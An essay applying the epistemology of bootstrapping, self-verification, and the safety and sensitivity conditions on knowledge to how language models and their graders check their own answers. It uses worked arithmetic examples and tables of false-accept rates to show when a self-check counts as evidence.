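Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, sets out the problem of how anyone could come to know that perception is reliable. It seems reasonable that nobody can have justified perceptual beliefs without a prior justified belief that perception is reliable. But it also seems that people need some justified perceptual beliefs before they can be justified in thinking perception reliable. If both claims are true, nobody can have either kind of justified belief.

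A second source only postpones the problem. The model could check its multiplication against a calculator, but it would first have to know that the calculator was reliable, perhaps from a manual, and then that it could read manuals reliably. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, nobody has infinitely many sources, so the model must eventually return to one it has already used.

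Rejecting Cohen's principle avoids this regress and fits ordinary judgements about knowledge. A child who reads a working clock seems to know the time without knowing anything about the clock's reliability. *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem* (2012) argues that denying her this knowledge over-intellectualises epistemology. But if Roxanne can know that her tank is full just by reading the gauge, she can apparently go on to learn that the gauge is reliable without ever checking it. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge.

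Melchior adds that one could also avoid the problem by rejecting closure, the principle that people can extend their knowledge by competent deduction. The model could then know that 23 × 17 is 391 and that it answered 391, but not know that its answer was correct. This is hard to accept, because the third claim so obviously follows from the other two.

Steup (2019), in *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge*, proposes that perceptual knowledge and knowledge of perception's reliability depend on each other, with neither coming first. James Van Cleve had already objected to a similar view, on which beliefs all become knowledge at once when they fit together well enough. His objection was that Roxanne could still reason exactly as before, except that she would come to know her premises and her conclusion at the same moment.

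Cohen's solution is that people have some justification for thinking perception reliable that does not come from perception. Crispin Wright similarly holds that people are entitled by default to rely on perception and other basic ways of forming beliefs. Either view might justify a system in relying on its most basic reasoning. Neither allows Roxanne to assume without evidence that her gauge is reliable, and it would be strange if either allowed a model to assume that it multiplies reliably, since that depends on how its training happened to go.

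### Where the reasoning goes wrong

People can bootstrap with any source, good or bad, and they always conclude that the source is reliable. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, argues that bootstrapping therefore often produces false beliefs, so reliabilists can reject it as an unreliable process. This assumes that the relevant process is bootstrapping in general, rather than bootstrapping with a good gauge. Briesen answers that reliabilists already have to decide how broadly to define a process, which is known as the generality problem. In the model's case, Briesen's argument counts against the score it gives itself only if we group the model with others that grade themselves in the same way, including bad ones.

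A further puzzle is how a process can be unreliable if each of its steps is reliable. Jonathan Weisberg finds the fault in the last step, the induction. His No Feedback principle is, roughly, that conclusions drawn from some evidence cannot serve as extra evidence for a claim that the original evidence does not support. The model's original evidence is a list of its answers, which alone does not indicate whether they are right. Adding "and each of them was right" based on the same list should therefore not help show that the model is reliable. If the model recalculates each product, it has new evidence, and the principle does not rule out the induction.

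Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that Weisberg bans too much, and that more modest restrictions would block the argument against reliabilism. Barnett's arguments point to a different objection, that the mistake occurs before the induction. If the gauge has five possible readings and gives them at random, the chance that it is right ten days running is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. So if Roxanne is entitled to believe that it was right every time, she can hardly remain unsure whether it is any good. A model that guessed at three-digit products would be even less likely to get ten right. Barnett concludes that the mistake comes at the second step in the table, when Roxanne trusts a reading from a source she has no reason to trust.

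Titelbaum looks at the investigation as a whole. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if the investigator, before starting,

- has no justification for the claim,
- knows that the investigation will not justify the claim's denial, and
- knows that it will justify the claim if the claim is true.

Titelbaum holds that, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss, a correct theory of justification will not allow no-lose investigations, in which the investigator knows beforehand that he will find nothing against his belief. In his example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is not. The rumour is true, and so are all the stories. But the king already knew that he would hear nothing against the rumour, and it would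 be absurd if he could justify believing it by ordering someone to supply favourable evidence.

A model that checks its answers by trusting them knows that it will judge them all correct. If simple reliabilism is right and the model is in fact reliable, those judgments will justify it in believing that it is reliable. A theory can avoid this result by holding that anyone who lacks justification for a claim is in a position to notice the lack. Titelbaum suggests that being able to notice this may be part of what makes a check independent, and an unreliable model that approves all its own answers can't notice it through its own checking.

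The ban doesn't exclude every worthless self-check. It depends on what the investigator knows beforehand, so it doesn't apply to a model that doesn't know its grader approves everything, though the score is just as worthless. It also allows a grader that rejects only one wrong answer in a thousand, because an unfavourable result is possible, even if it hardly ever occurs. For most real checks, it is more useful to ask how much evidence they provide.

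Roger White and Barnett each arrived at a principle that gives an amount. A source's expected reliability is the average of the reliabilities it might have, weighted by how likely each one is:

ER = Σ P(reliability = *r*) × *r*.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions in some subject and, as far as anyone can tell, is equally likely to be always right or just guessing. Its expected reliability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. If there is no other evidence about a question and no bias towards "yes" or "no", 75% is also the right confidence to have in its answer.

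Barnett uses this to show that someone can bootstrap without fully believing any answer. Suppose the model gives each of its answers 90% confidence instead. Over a long series, it should then expect 90% of them to be right. But the only likely results are that all of them are right or that about half are, and these average 90% only if the first has a probability of 80%. The model's confidence that it is always right has therefore risen from 50% to 80%, although nobody has tested it. If it gives each answer 75% confidence, that figure stays at 50%.

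Michael Bergmann is more tolerant of circular reasoning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that it fails when someone already doubts the source, but may be harmless otherwise. A person who suspects that her colour vision is faulty loses her justification for beliefs based on it, so she cannot use those beliefs to remove the suspicion. An objection in the encyclopedia is that Roxanne is merely ignorant about her gauge and has no doubts about it, yet her procedure still seems worthless. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, also finds recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge unsatisfactory. Even if Bergmann is right, his view helps little with self-verification, because people usually ask a model to check its work when they suspect that it may be wrong.

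### A source that vouches for itself

Unlike Roxanne's gauge, which shows only how much fuel there is, a language model can also output the claim that it is reliable. This is self-endorsement, which Barnett calls "self-verification". His example is Raymond, who visits an island where knights always answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" The stranger says yes, and Raymond believes him. Thomas Reid mocked this kind of procedure in the eighteenth century, when he compared using reason to defend reason with asking a man whether he is honest.

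Raymond's belief is unjustified, but his question, unlike Roxanne's procedure, could have produced an unfavourable answer, because a fool may say no. A yes can therefore be evidence that the stranger is a knight. Barnett calculates the strength of this evidence for another visitor, Carol, who knows that the stranger is either a knight or a fool and thinks the two equally likely. A knight always says yes to her question and a fool says yes half the time, so a yes raises the probability that he is a knight from one-half to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds.

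If the stranger instead says that another islander is a knight, and that islander is also equally likely to be a knight or a fool, Carol should be three-quarters confident that the claim is true. The stranger's claim to be a knight is therefore weaker evidence than his claim that someone else is, even though he is equally reliable on both subjects. This is because a fool can be wrong about someone else in two ways, by calling a fool a knight or a knight a fool. He can be wrong about himself only by claiming to be a knight, so all his mistakes about himself are favourable.

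Barnett calls this a selection effect and does not think it shows that self-endorsement is specially defective, because the effect can also make self-endorsement the stronger evidence. If only one islander in five were a knight and the rest were fools, the stranger's claim about himself would raise Carol's confidence from 20% to 33%, but his claim about the other islander would raise it only to 27%.

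A stranger's claim to be a knight, who always tells the truth, is even weaker evidence of his reliability if he could be a knave, who always lies. Suppose he is equally likely to be a knight, a knave or a fool, who answers at random. If he says he is a knight, the probability that he is one rises from one-third to 40%, but so does the probability that he is a knave, because a knave would falsely give the same answer. His expected reliability therefore stays at 50%.

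These calculations assume that the source has no particular bias about itself, and for language models that assumption is doubtful. Developers could train a good model and a bad one to describe themselves as accurate, and then the description would be no evidence at all. Models' tendency to be overconfident in answers that appear to be their own is another reason for caution. (A system that tries to prove its own reliability also runs into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic.)

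Barnett concludes that asking a source about its own reliability is not a distinct kind of mistake. Raymond goes wrong because he has no reason to believe the stranger about anything, whether knighthood or the weather. Barnett is explaining only why circular procedures fail to give justification, and he leaves open whether they have a further defect that prevents knowledge. He also thinks that people may be justified in relying on their own perception, memory and reasoning without first establishing that these are reliable, although they cannot rely on gauges or strangers in this way. If so, they may be able to use their faculties to assess those same faculties.

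It is unclear which side of this line a model's self-check falls on. When a model reads its old answers in a log, it seems to be in Roxanne's position. When it works out 23 × 17 again, it is more like a person using her own reasoning, and on Barnett's view it might need no prior proof that it can multiply. But the new calculation is a useful check on the log only if it can give a different answer when the log is wrong.

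### When a second pass is evidence

Suppose 800 of a model's 1,000 answers are right, and a second pass accepts 95% of the right ones, or 760. If it also accepts 90% of the 200 wrong ones, or 180, then 760 of the 940 accepted answers are right. That is 81%, barely better than the 80% the model started with. If it accepts only 10% of the wrong ones, or 20, then 760 of the 780 accepted answers are right, which is 97%.

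| How the model marks its answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the log | 100% | 100% | 80% | None rejected |
| Second pass that misses most errors | 95% | 90% | 81% | 67% |
| Second pass that misses half | 95% | 50% | 88% | 29% |
| Second pass that misses few | 95% | 10% | 97% | 18% |

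The top row is bootstrapping, and the row below it is only slightly better. The weak second pass in that row rejects 60 answers, so it is not a no-lose investigation. But 40 of those answers are right, so discarding all 60 would remove two right answers for every wrong one.

How many errors a second pass misses depends largely on what caused them. Suppose that 180 of the 200 wrong products come from a faulty rule for carrying digits, and the other 20 from random slips. A model that multiplies again by the same rule will repeat the 180 mistakes and approve them. Even if it catches all 20 slips, it will accept 90% of its errors. Further passes of the same kind will not help, because they will repeat the same 180 mistakes.

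Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that self-checking has a basic limit. In their view, if training has consistently taught a model an error, every sample will repeat it, and the model's evaluation of its own work will amplify a systematic bias. They conclude that self-checking can detect symptoms of unreliability, such as inconsistent answers, but cannot verify correctness. They propose writing out a model's reasoning patterns in a form that people can inspect and approve.

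Their argument is strong against resampling, which looks only for disagreement, but it does not cover every self-check, because checking an answer can use different abilities from producing it. Schoolchildren used to check products by "casting out nines", which means adding up a number's digits until one digit is left. To check 23 × 17, they reduced 23 to 5 and 17 to 8, multiplied these to get 40, and reduced that to 4. The correct product, 391, also reduces to 4 and passes, while 381 reduces to 3 and fails. A model with a faulty rule for carrying could still do this check correctly, because the check never applies that rule to the original numbers. The model could therefore reject 381 without being able to find the right product.

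Casting out nines can't detect swapped digits, because the order of the digits doesn't change their sum, so it passes 319. This matters little if the model's mistakes come from carrying and rarely swap two digits. The check needs to fail in different cases from the original method, but the same model can run both. A check by a different model does little to catch an error that both models learned from similar training data.

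For the same reason, repeating a check helps only if later passes catch errors that earlier ones missed. If two passes each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both, and 99.7% of the answers that pass both are right. If the second pass always gives the same verdicts as the first, the figure stays at 97%, however many times the model repeats the check.

To use any of these figures, someone has to know how many wrong answers the check lets through, and bootstrapping cannot supply that number. If the model counts every answer that passes as right, it will find no errors among them and estimate the check's false-accept rate as zero. Roxanne would need a dipstick, or some other way to measure her fuel without the gauge. Similarly, measuring the check's false-accept rate requires a sample of the model's answers, including some that the check accepted, that someone has marked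 by other means.

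## Safety: could the system easily have been wrong?

A check's false-accept rate is an average over many answers, so it doesn't show whether the check passed a particular right answer by luck. The model that read yesterday's test report by mistake was right that its leap-year function was correct, but it would have believed this even if the function had contained a bug. Many philosophers would say that the model lacked knowledge because it could so easily have been wrong. They call a belief safe when it could not easily have been false.

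### What safety requires

Philosophers explain "easily" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. A world is close if it differs little from the actual one in the respects that matter. Roughly, a belief is safe if it is true in every close world in which the person holds it. The man at the stopped clock has an unsafe belief, because he could easily have looked a minute later, and his belief would then have been false.

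The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* sets out three main versions. In Ernest Sosa's, from 1999, a belief that *p* is safe if

B(*p*) □→ *p*: if the person were to believe that *p*, *p* would be true.

Sosa allows no exceptions among the close worlds, but Robert Nozick's example of a grandmother shows that some close worlds should not count. She sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, his family would have kept him away and told her he was well, and she would have believed them. She still knows he is well, because she is looking at him. So the condition should cover only worlds in which she forms her belief in the same way, and Sosa's later version includes this restriction.

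Duncan Pritchard bases his version of safety on the idea that luck comes in degrees. A person is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses them by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre. He therefore requires a belief formed in the same way to be true in all the very close possible worlds, but only in most of the other nearby ones.

Timothy Williamson's version is the broadest: "If one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case." A similar case may involve a slightly different proposition, or a slightly different basis for believing it. Williamson thinks our judgements about which cases are similar depend partly on our judgements about knowledge, so he does not offer this as a way to find out who knows what. For this reason, *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) leaves him off its list of philosophers who make safety a substantive condition on knowledge.

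All three versions allow knowledge despite remote possibilities of error. Someone could have rigged a model's calculator to display 391 whatever the user enters. If nobody came close to doing so, a model that uses the calculator can know that 23 × 17 is 391. It does not have to rule out the rigging, or even know that the possibility is remote. But if someone rigged half the calculators in the office and happened to skip this one, the model does not know the product, although its evidence is the same.

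Safety is also different from a low error rate. Williamson (2009) argues in *Probability and Danger* that safety is modal, concerning what could easily happen, rather than probabilistic. He appeals to everyday usage, in which someone who was shot was not safe from being shot, however small the risk had been. Someone who was safe from each possible attacker was safe from being shot, even though many small risks can add up to a large one. So a false-accept rate of 1% does not settle whether a particular accepted answer is safe. The errors may all come from problems with ten-digit numbers, in which case an answer to 23 × 17 was in no danger of being wrong, or they may come from a fault that could have affected any answer.

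### Lucky guesses at necessary truths

Sosa's formula works poorly for mathematics. Suppose someone who cannot do the sums tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The coin picks the first equation, which is true in every possible world, so there is no close world in which the person believes it falsely. The belief therefore counts as safe, though it is obviously not knowledge. The same goes for a model that picks at random between 381 and 391 and happens to pick 391. Claims about products, the validity of proofs and the correctness of a given program are necessarily true if they are true at all, so this version is almost no use for judging the answers that systems most often check.

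Pritchard and Williamson both respond that a belief can be unsafe because the believer could easily have held a false belief in a different proposition. On their accounts, the random model's belief is unsafe because the model could easily have believed that the product was 381. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* argues that such proposals do not explain which other propositions are relevant, and suggests that a belief is safe if and only if the believer could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question.

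The rule works well for the random model, but its result for the coin depends on which question the person was answering. If it was "Which of these two equations is true?", the person could easily have given a false answer. If it was "What is 42 × 17?", a different toss would have left the person with no answer to that question.

Safety also has trouble with a faulty program that prints 391 in reply to every multiplication. When a user asks for 23 × 17, the program could not easily have answered that question wrongly, but it plainly does not know the product. To rule out knowledge here, the safety condition has to cover similar questions, such as 23 × 19, and someone has to decide how similar they must be. This is the generality problem again, and Williamson accepts that safety faces it as much as reliabilism does.

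Roland and Cogburn (2024), in *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, argue that Pritchard's later changes do not help. He also required that the belief come from an ability, and then recast safety as protection against risk instead of luck. They end with the radical suggestion that the failure in these cases may lie in the believing rather than in luck. This has some appeal when a model picks a number at random, since a random choice of text is poor evidence of a belief, but it is harder to accept when a person sincerely trusts the coin.

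### What counts as a nearby case for a model

When a language model chooses its words partly at random, another run of the same prompt is about as close a case as possible, because only the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, has to change. If two runs give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, so the model could easily have been wrong.

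Agreement between repeated runs shows less than disagreement does. A model that gets a question wrong in one run out of five will still get it right ten times in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs would give a different answer, a developer needs about 300 consecutive runs that agree. Repeating the prompt at a temperature of zero doesn't show whether a slightly different prompt would have changed the answer.

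Users could easily have worded a question differently, so paraphrases are nearby cases too. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked seven models from 2023 or earlier for the birth dates of 128 people with Wikipedia pages. They worded each request in 32 ways, for example by changing "date" to "day" or moving the format instruction. They turned the randomness down as far as they could, so the differences came from the wording. GPT-4, the best model, gave the right date in only 54.4% of its replies. When all 32 replies about a person agreed, the date was right 90.8% of the time.

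Jacomy and Borra think luck is ruled out when a model's answers agree perfectly across rewordings of a question, and conclude that GPT-4 knew when Steve Jobs was born. Their own results suggest that this test is too generous. Falcon-7B, a small open model, gave perfectly consistent dates for 20 people but was right about only one. Rewording the question about that person produced no false answers, just as with GPT-4 and Jobs. But the same method gave wrong dates for the other 19, so on Williamson's version of safety, the model could easily have been wrong in a similar case.

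Changing the random seed or paraphrasing the question is not enough to test whether a model could easily have been wrong, because the model may make the same mistake every time. Suppose a model applies the rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year. Repeated sampling gives the same result for 1900 and 2000: the model always answers yes. That answer is wrong for 1900, and it is right for 2000 only because 2000 is divisible by 400, which the rule ignores. Asking about other years exposes the fault, and this is a fair test of the answer about 2000 because anyone asking about that year could easily have asked about another century year.

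The same model also outputs that 2024 was a leap year. Its rule seems good enough for knowledge in this case, since it gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. Whether a belief is safe can therefore depend on which questions are close to the one the user asked, even when the model applies the same rule to all of them.

Measuring nearness by how much the input changes can mislead. Vandenburgh points out that if a patient stands a few centimetres to one side, almost every pixel of an X-ray may change, although this could easily have happened. In another example, a hacker makes a healthy patient's X-ray look exactly like an infected patient's. The two images are identical, but the world with the hacker is remote. The same is true of text. "23 × 17" and "23 × 71" contain the same characters but have different answers, and "What are seventeen twenty-threes?" looks quite different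 from "23 × 17" but means the same thing.

Rerunning a model also tests it only against the world as it is. This limit doesn't matter in arithmetic, where the facts could not have been different, but it does matter for facts that change. Suppose a model with no internet access answers that a certain team leads its league, because the team was leading when the model's training ended. The team still leads, but only because a rival missed a penalty yesterday. Every run and every paraphrase gives the same true answer, even though it could easily have been false.

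Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, makes a related distinction. A trained model inherits the effects of corrections that people made before its training ended, but a new fact can affect its answers only through a live route, such as a search, a sensor or code that it runs. He predicts that checking for self-consistency will help most when a model's problem is incoherence, and looking things up when it lacks access to a record. Experiments need to test these predictions, but they fit the league example, in which a search would help and further runs would not.

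### Right answers from the wrong features

Vandenburgh's main example of an accurate system with unsafe outputs is the chest X-ray classifier that relied partly on the space above patients' shoulders to detect Covid-19. A reliabilist may have no objection to the classifier if it performs well in hospitals, but Vandenburgh compares a doctor who relies on it to a court that knows only that one company runs 80% of a city's buses. That company probably owns the bus that caused a particular crash, but the court would have believed this even if another company's bus had caused it. Few people would think the evidence good enough to end the inquiry or punish the company.

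To find out whether a classifier's outputs are safe, Vandenburgh suggests looking for cases that have the irrelevant feature but not the disease. DeGrave and colleagues had made such images by combining healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients' X-rays, and the classifier did worse on them. He concludes that the classifier can be right when a small change in the circumstances would have made it wrong. A correct diagnosis of an infected patient is unsafe if the classifier would have given the same diagnosis to a healthy patient standing in the same position.

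Using an irrelevant feature does not always make an output unsafe. In his example, a program has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It calculates *x* + 0.3*xy*, where *y* is also 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with the question, and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. The result is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3, depending on *y*, when *x* is 1. So *y* never changes the report, and the program is always right.

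The argument is less convincing for some other shortcuts. A classifier might tell gulls from warblers by whether the picture contains water. Vandenburgh counts its correct answers as unsafe, because it would mistake a warbler in front of water for a gull. But if warblers hardly ever appear in front of water, it is not obvious that this mistake could easily have happened. He holds that a doctored image that nobody is likely to submit is too remote to matter, and by the same standard the bird classifier's correct answers might count as safe. The X-ray case is stronger, since healthy patients can easily stand in any position.

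Safety also depends on where a system is used. A classifier that mistakes SARS for Covid may give safe diagnoses in a city without SARS. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe, because each patient it correctly diagnosed could easily have been one with SARS. Vandenburgh compares this to Alvin Goldman's case of a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of façades that look just like barns. The textbook verdict is that the driver does not know it is a barn, even though he sees well and is right. Many epistemologists disagree with that verdict.

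A model that grades answers could rely on a shortcut too. It might approve solutions because they are neatly laid out, and do well as long as neat solutions are usually right. If developers then trained the model that writes the solutions to lay out every one neatly, the grader's approvals would become unsafe, even though the grader had not changed. Testing the grader on neat solutions with wrong answers would reveal the shortcut in advance.

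### A safe answer and a safe verdict

An answer and the verdict "this is correct" are separate outputs, and either can be safe without the other. Suppose a user asks a model for a factor of 391 other than 1 and 391. The model guesses 17, but could just as easily have guessed 19. It then multiplies 17 by 23, gets 391 and declares its answer correct. Although the guess was unsafe, the verdict is safe because the same kind of check would have rejected 19, since 19 × 20 is 380 and 19 × 21 is 399. Once the model relies on the multiplication instead of the guess, its belief that 17 is a factor is also safe.

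In the opposite case, a model multiplies two-digit numbers so well that it could not easily have got 23 × 17 wrong, but its grader prints "correct" or "incorrect" at random and this time prints "correct". The answer is safe, but the verdict is unsafe because the grader could easily have rejected a right answer. Sosa's formula does not detect this fault, because the answer is right in every close world in which the system accepts it. The rule about questions does, because the system could easily have given a false answer to "Is this correct?"

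Suppose the random grader is replaced with one that approves everything. If the solver could not easily have been wrong, neither could this grader, so even the rule about questions counts its verdicts as safe. But their safety comes entirely from the solver's answers, and the check adds nothing. Finding out whether a check can detect errors requires testing it on wrong answers, including ones that this solver would never have produced.

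### Sensitivity and the belief that one is not mistaken

Safety has largely replaced an older condition, as *Beware of Safety* notes. In 1981, Nozick proposed that someone knows that *p* only if, had *p* been false, they would not have believed it by the same method. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity:

¬*p* □→ ¬B(*p*): if *p* were false, the person would not believe that *p*.

The sensitivity condition is not equivalent to Sosa's formula, although it looks like its contrapositive, with the two halves swapped and negated. David Lewis gave an example of why such sentences cannot be reversed in this way. Suppose Boris wants to avoid Olga, who would like to see him. It may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone. It does not follow that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, since he wanted to go without her there.

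A belief can therefore pass one test and fail the other. In an example of Goldman's, Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer that happens to show the correct figure, 38°C. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. Her belief is sensitive but unsafe, because in other close worlds she reads a wrong figure and believes it. In Sosa's example of the reverse, someone drops a bag down a well-maintained rubbish chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. The belief is insensitive, because the person would still have held it if the bag had snagged on the way. It can still be safe, because bags hardly ever snag in that chute.

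The difference matters most for beliefs about one's own errors. Suppose a model reads in a user's calendar that a meeting is at three, and adds, "I am not mistaken about that." The second belief cannot be sensitive:

1. It is false only if the model believes that the meeting is at three and the meeting is at some other time.
2. So in the closest world where it is false, the model still believes that the meeting is at three.
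3. Anyone who believes this and considers whether they are mistaken will conclude that they are not.
4. So the model would believe that it was not mistaken even if it was.

The same belief can be safe. If the calendar could not easily have been wrong, then in every close world where the model reads that the meeting is at three, its belief is true.

Further checking does not make the belief sensitive. If a second look at the calendar had revealed an error, the model would have corrected it and would no longer be mistaken. The model is therefore mistaken only in worlds where the second look also failed.

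"My output is correct" differs from "my final judgement is free of error" because an output still exists after the system rejects it. If a model had written 381 for 23 × 17, casting out nines would have exposed the error, so its approval of 391 is sensitive to that mistake. It is not sensitive to swapped digits, because 319 also passes. A self-check can therefore make a system's belief about a particular piece of text sensitive, but not its belief that its final judgement is free of error.

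If knowledge required sensitivity, the model could know that the meeting was at three without being able to know that it was not mistaken about the time, even though the second obviously follows from the first. Nozick accepted this kind of result and so rejected closure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts avoiding this result as a major advantage of safety.

Safety has a drawback here as well. If Roxanne's fuel gauge could not easily have failed, then her belief that the gauge was right today is safe, even though her procedure could never have revealed a fault. Sensitivity explains what is wrong with her reasoning, but someone who prefers safety needs another explanation, such as her lack of any reason to trust the gauge.

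### Can there be knowledge without safety?

Critics have described people who seem to know something they could easily have been wrong about. In a 2004 example from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh, a man drinks a glass of water that he correctly believes is pure. The woman beside him would have slipped a tasteless toxin into it if she had not just won the lottery. Neta and Rohrbaugh think he knows the water is pure. They distinguish him from the driver among the fake barns because the façades are really there, but the toxin never got into the glass.

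A defender of safety can deny that the man knows, because he escaped a false belief only through a lottery draw. Williamson instead individuates the bases of beliefs very finely, so that drinking pure water and drinking water with an undetectable toxin are different bases, even if the drinker cannot tell them apart. The world with the toxin then does not make the man's belief unsafe. But if this is legitimate, it is hard to see why looking at a barn and looking at a façade are not different bases too, which would give the driver knowledge. Williamson can answer that similarity was never supposed to be independent of judgements about knowledge, but then safety cannot settle a disputed case.

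The same choice arises for a model that runs its tests on the only working server out of twenty, when the other nineteen always print "pass". Its belief is unsafe if its basis is "a report from a test server", but may be safe if its basis is "a report from a working test server".

In a 2005 example from Juan Comesaña, Andy is holding a Halloween party at his house and has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left road. He does not want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. One guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. He asks Judy the way and believes her. Comesaña says the guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have formed the same belief on the same basis and been wrong.

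*Safety*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, argues that the guest's belief was safe after all. Judy's directions are right provided the guest does not look like Michael. He has already decided against the costume by the time he reaches the crossroads, so this condition holds in all the close worlds. The chapter therefore revises the safety requirement so that a source can give someone knowledge if its accuracy depends on a condition that could not easily have failed, even if the person knows nothing about it.

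The reply depends on how settled the guest's decision was. If he had tossed a coin to choose his costume, the condition could easily have failed. The chapter accepts that his belief would then be unsafe, and finds it more natural to deny that he knows where the party is. Comesaña considered this variation and still thought the guest knew. Anyone who agrees with him must either give up the claim that all knowledge is safe or count directions from a Judy who has just seen "Michael" as a different basis for belief.

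## Knowledge-first epistemology and knowing that one knows

Disputes like the one about the Halloween party are hard to settle, partly because nobody can apply the safety condition without some prior idea of who knows what. That would be a serious defect in a definition of knowledge, but Williamson explains in *Where Did It Come From?* (2022) that he never expected knowledge to have a definition. Philosophers kept proposing definitions and adding clauses to handle counterexamples, and he saw no sign that they were getting closer to the truth. He proposed to start from knowledge and use it to explain belief, evidence and assertion, an approach he called "knowledge first".

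### Knowledge, evidence and assertion

On the usual view, knowledge combines a belief, which is in the mind, with the truth of that belief, which generally depends on something outside the mind. Williamson holds instead that knowing is itself a mental state. It is factive, which means that a person can be in that state only with respect to something true. Seeing that the tank is full and remembering that it was full yesterday are also factive, and he counts both as ways of knowing. As Li (2021) puts it in *Accidentally True Beliefs and the Williamsonian Mental State of Knowing*, knowing is the most general factive mental state. Believing is not factive, because someone who correctly believes that the tank is full could have held the same belief if it were empty.

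Williamson defends the idea that a state of mind can depend on the outside world by pointing out that the content of beliefs already does. If tigers had never evolved and a different species that looked exactly the same lived in their place, people with brains just like ours would say "There are tigers", but their belief would be about the other species. If the outside world helps to determine *what* someone believes, he argues, it can also help to determine whether they know it or merely believe it. Elizabeth Fricker has objected that one can accept the first claim without the second.

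Williamson finds some support in psychology. In a 2019 experiment by Horschler, Santos and MacLean, rhesus monkeys watched a person see fruit go into one of two boxes. While the person's view was blocked, either the box opened and closed with the fruit still inside, or the fruit came out and went straight back in. When the fruit had stayed put, the monkeys looked longer if the person then reached for the wrong box than if the person reached for the right one, a sign of surprise. When the fruit had moved, they showed no such difference. The person had a true and reasonable belief in both cases, so monkeys that tracked beliefs should have been surprised by the wrong choice both times. Williamson concludes that they were tracking knowledge, though the experimenters speak only of "awareness". Even if he is right, the result shows how monkeys understand other minds and doesn't settle what knowledge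 is.

Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is exactly what that person knows. On this view, the fact that a model's leap-year function passed the tests is part of the model's evidence if the model knows it, but not if the model only believes it, however confidently.

Williamson holds that one should assert something only if one knows it. A model breaks this rule if it prints "this function is correct" without knowing that the function is correct, even if it is. A different rule would let speakers assert whatever they can defend with reasons. Williamson thinks this would give too much weight to "smooth-talking confabulation", which he calls a professional skill of philosophers. Language models have the same skill, since they can write fluent arguments for wrong answers.

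Someone who breaks the rule may still have an excuse. If a thief steals a book that you promised to return, you break your promise but are not to blame. The model that mistook yesterday's test report for today's also broke the rule but had an excuse. Many philosophers would call its belief justified. Williamson replies that only beliefs that amount to knowledge are fully justified, and that these philosophers are praising the believer's habits rather than the belief.

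### The good case and the bad case

Suppose that on Monday a model tests its function and the function passes. On Tuesday it changes the function and introduces a bug, but the testing program crashes and the model rereads Monday's report, so it sees exactly the same text on both days. A sceptic may argue that the model therefore has the same evidence on both days, and that since Tuesday's evidence doesn't show that the function passed, Monday's doesn't either.

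Williamson rejects the first step. On Monday, the model knows that the function it has just written passed its tests, so its evidence includes this fact. On Tuesday, its evidence includes only that a report lists the function as having passed. For all the model knows on Tuesday, it is in a good case like Monday's, but on Monday it knows that it is not in a bad case like Tuesday's, because it knows that its function passed. The possibility of an undetectable mistake therefore doesn't remove its knowledge when it has made no mistake.

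In one sense, this meets the infallibilist's demand, because evidence that includes a fact rules out every possibility in which the fact is false. But the method the model used to get that evidence can still fail, as it did on Tuesday.

Critics object that people should be able to tell what their evidence is, and the model on Tuesday cannot. Williamson answers that, for any interesting condition, people can sometimes be in it without being able to recognise that they are. *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* accepts his argument about one kind of recognition, which it calls doxastic, but argues that evidence can still be transparent in an epistemic sense, and that this is enough to revive the objection. Whoever is right, Williamson's theory doesn't provide a way to tell whether today is like Monday or like Tuesday.

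### What a machine would need

Williamson allows that young children, animals and "perhaps robots with AI" can know things. In his view, animals have cognitive systems in order to get knowledge to act on, and they can know things without being able to reflect on their beliefs or defend them. To know something, a machine would then need states that depend on the facts in the right way and guide what it does. Training a model on problems with known answers selects for correct answers, somewhat as evolution selects for animals that can find food. But the comparison with animals holds only in part, because language models also learn by predicting text, whether or not the text is true.

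Fierro and colleagues interpret Williamson's view as requiring a model to have a "knowledge bank" that contains the proposition. In 2024 they reported that they knew of nobody who had identified such a component. But knowledge is factive, meaning that only true propositions can be known, so nobody could find it by looking only inside a model. Suppose a model has stored the claim that a certain team leads its league. If the team loses its lead overnight, the model no longer knows the claim, though nothing inside the model has changed.

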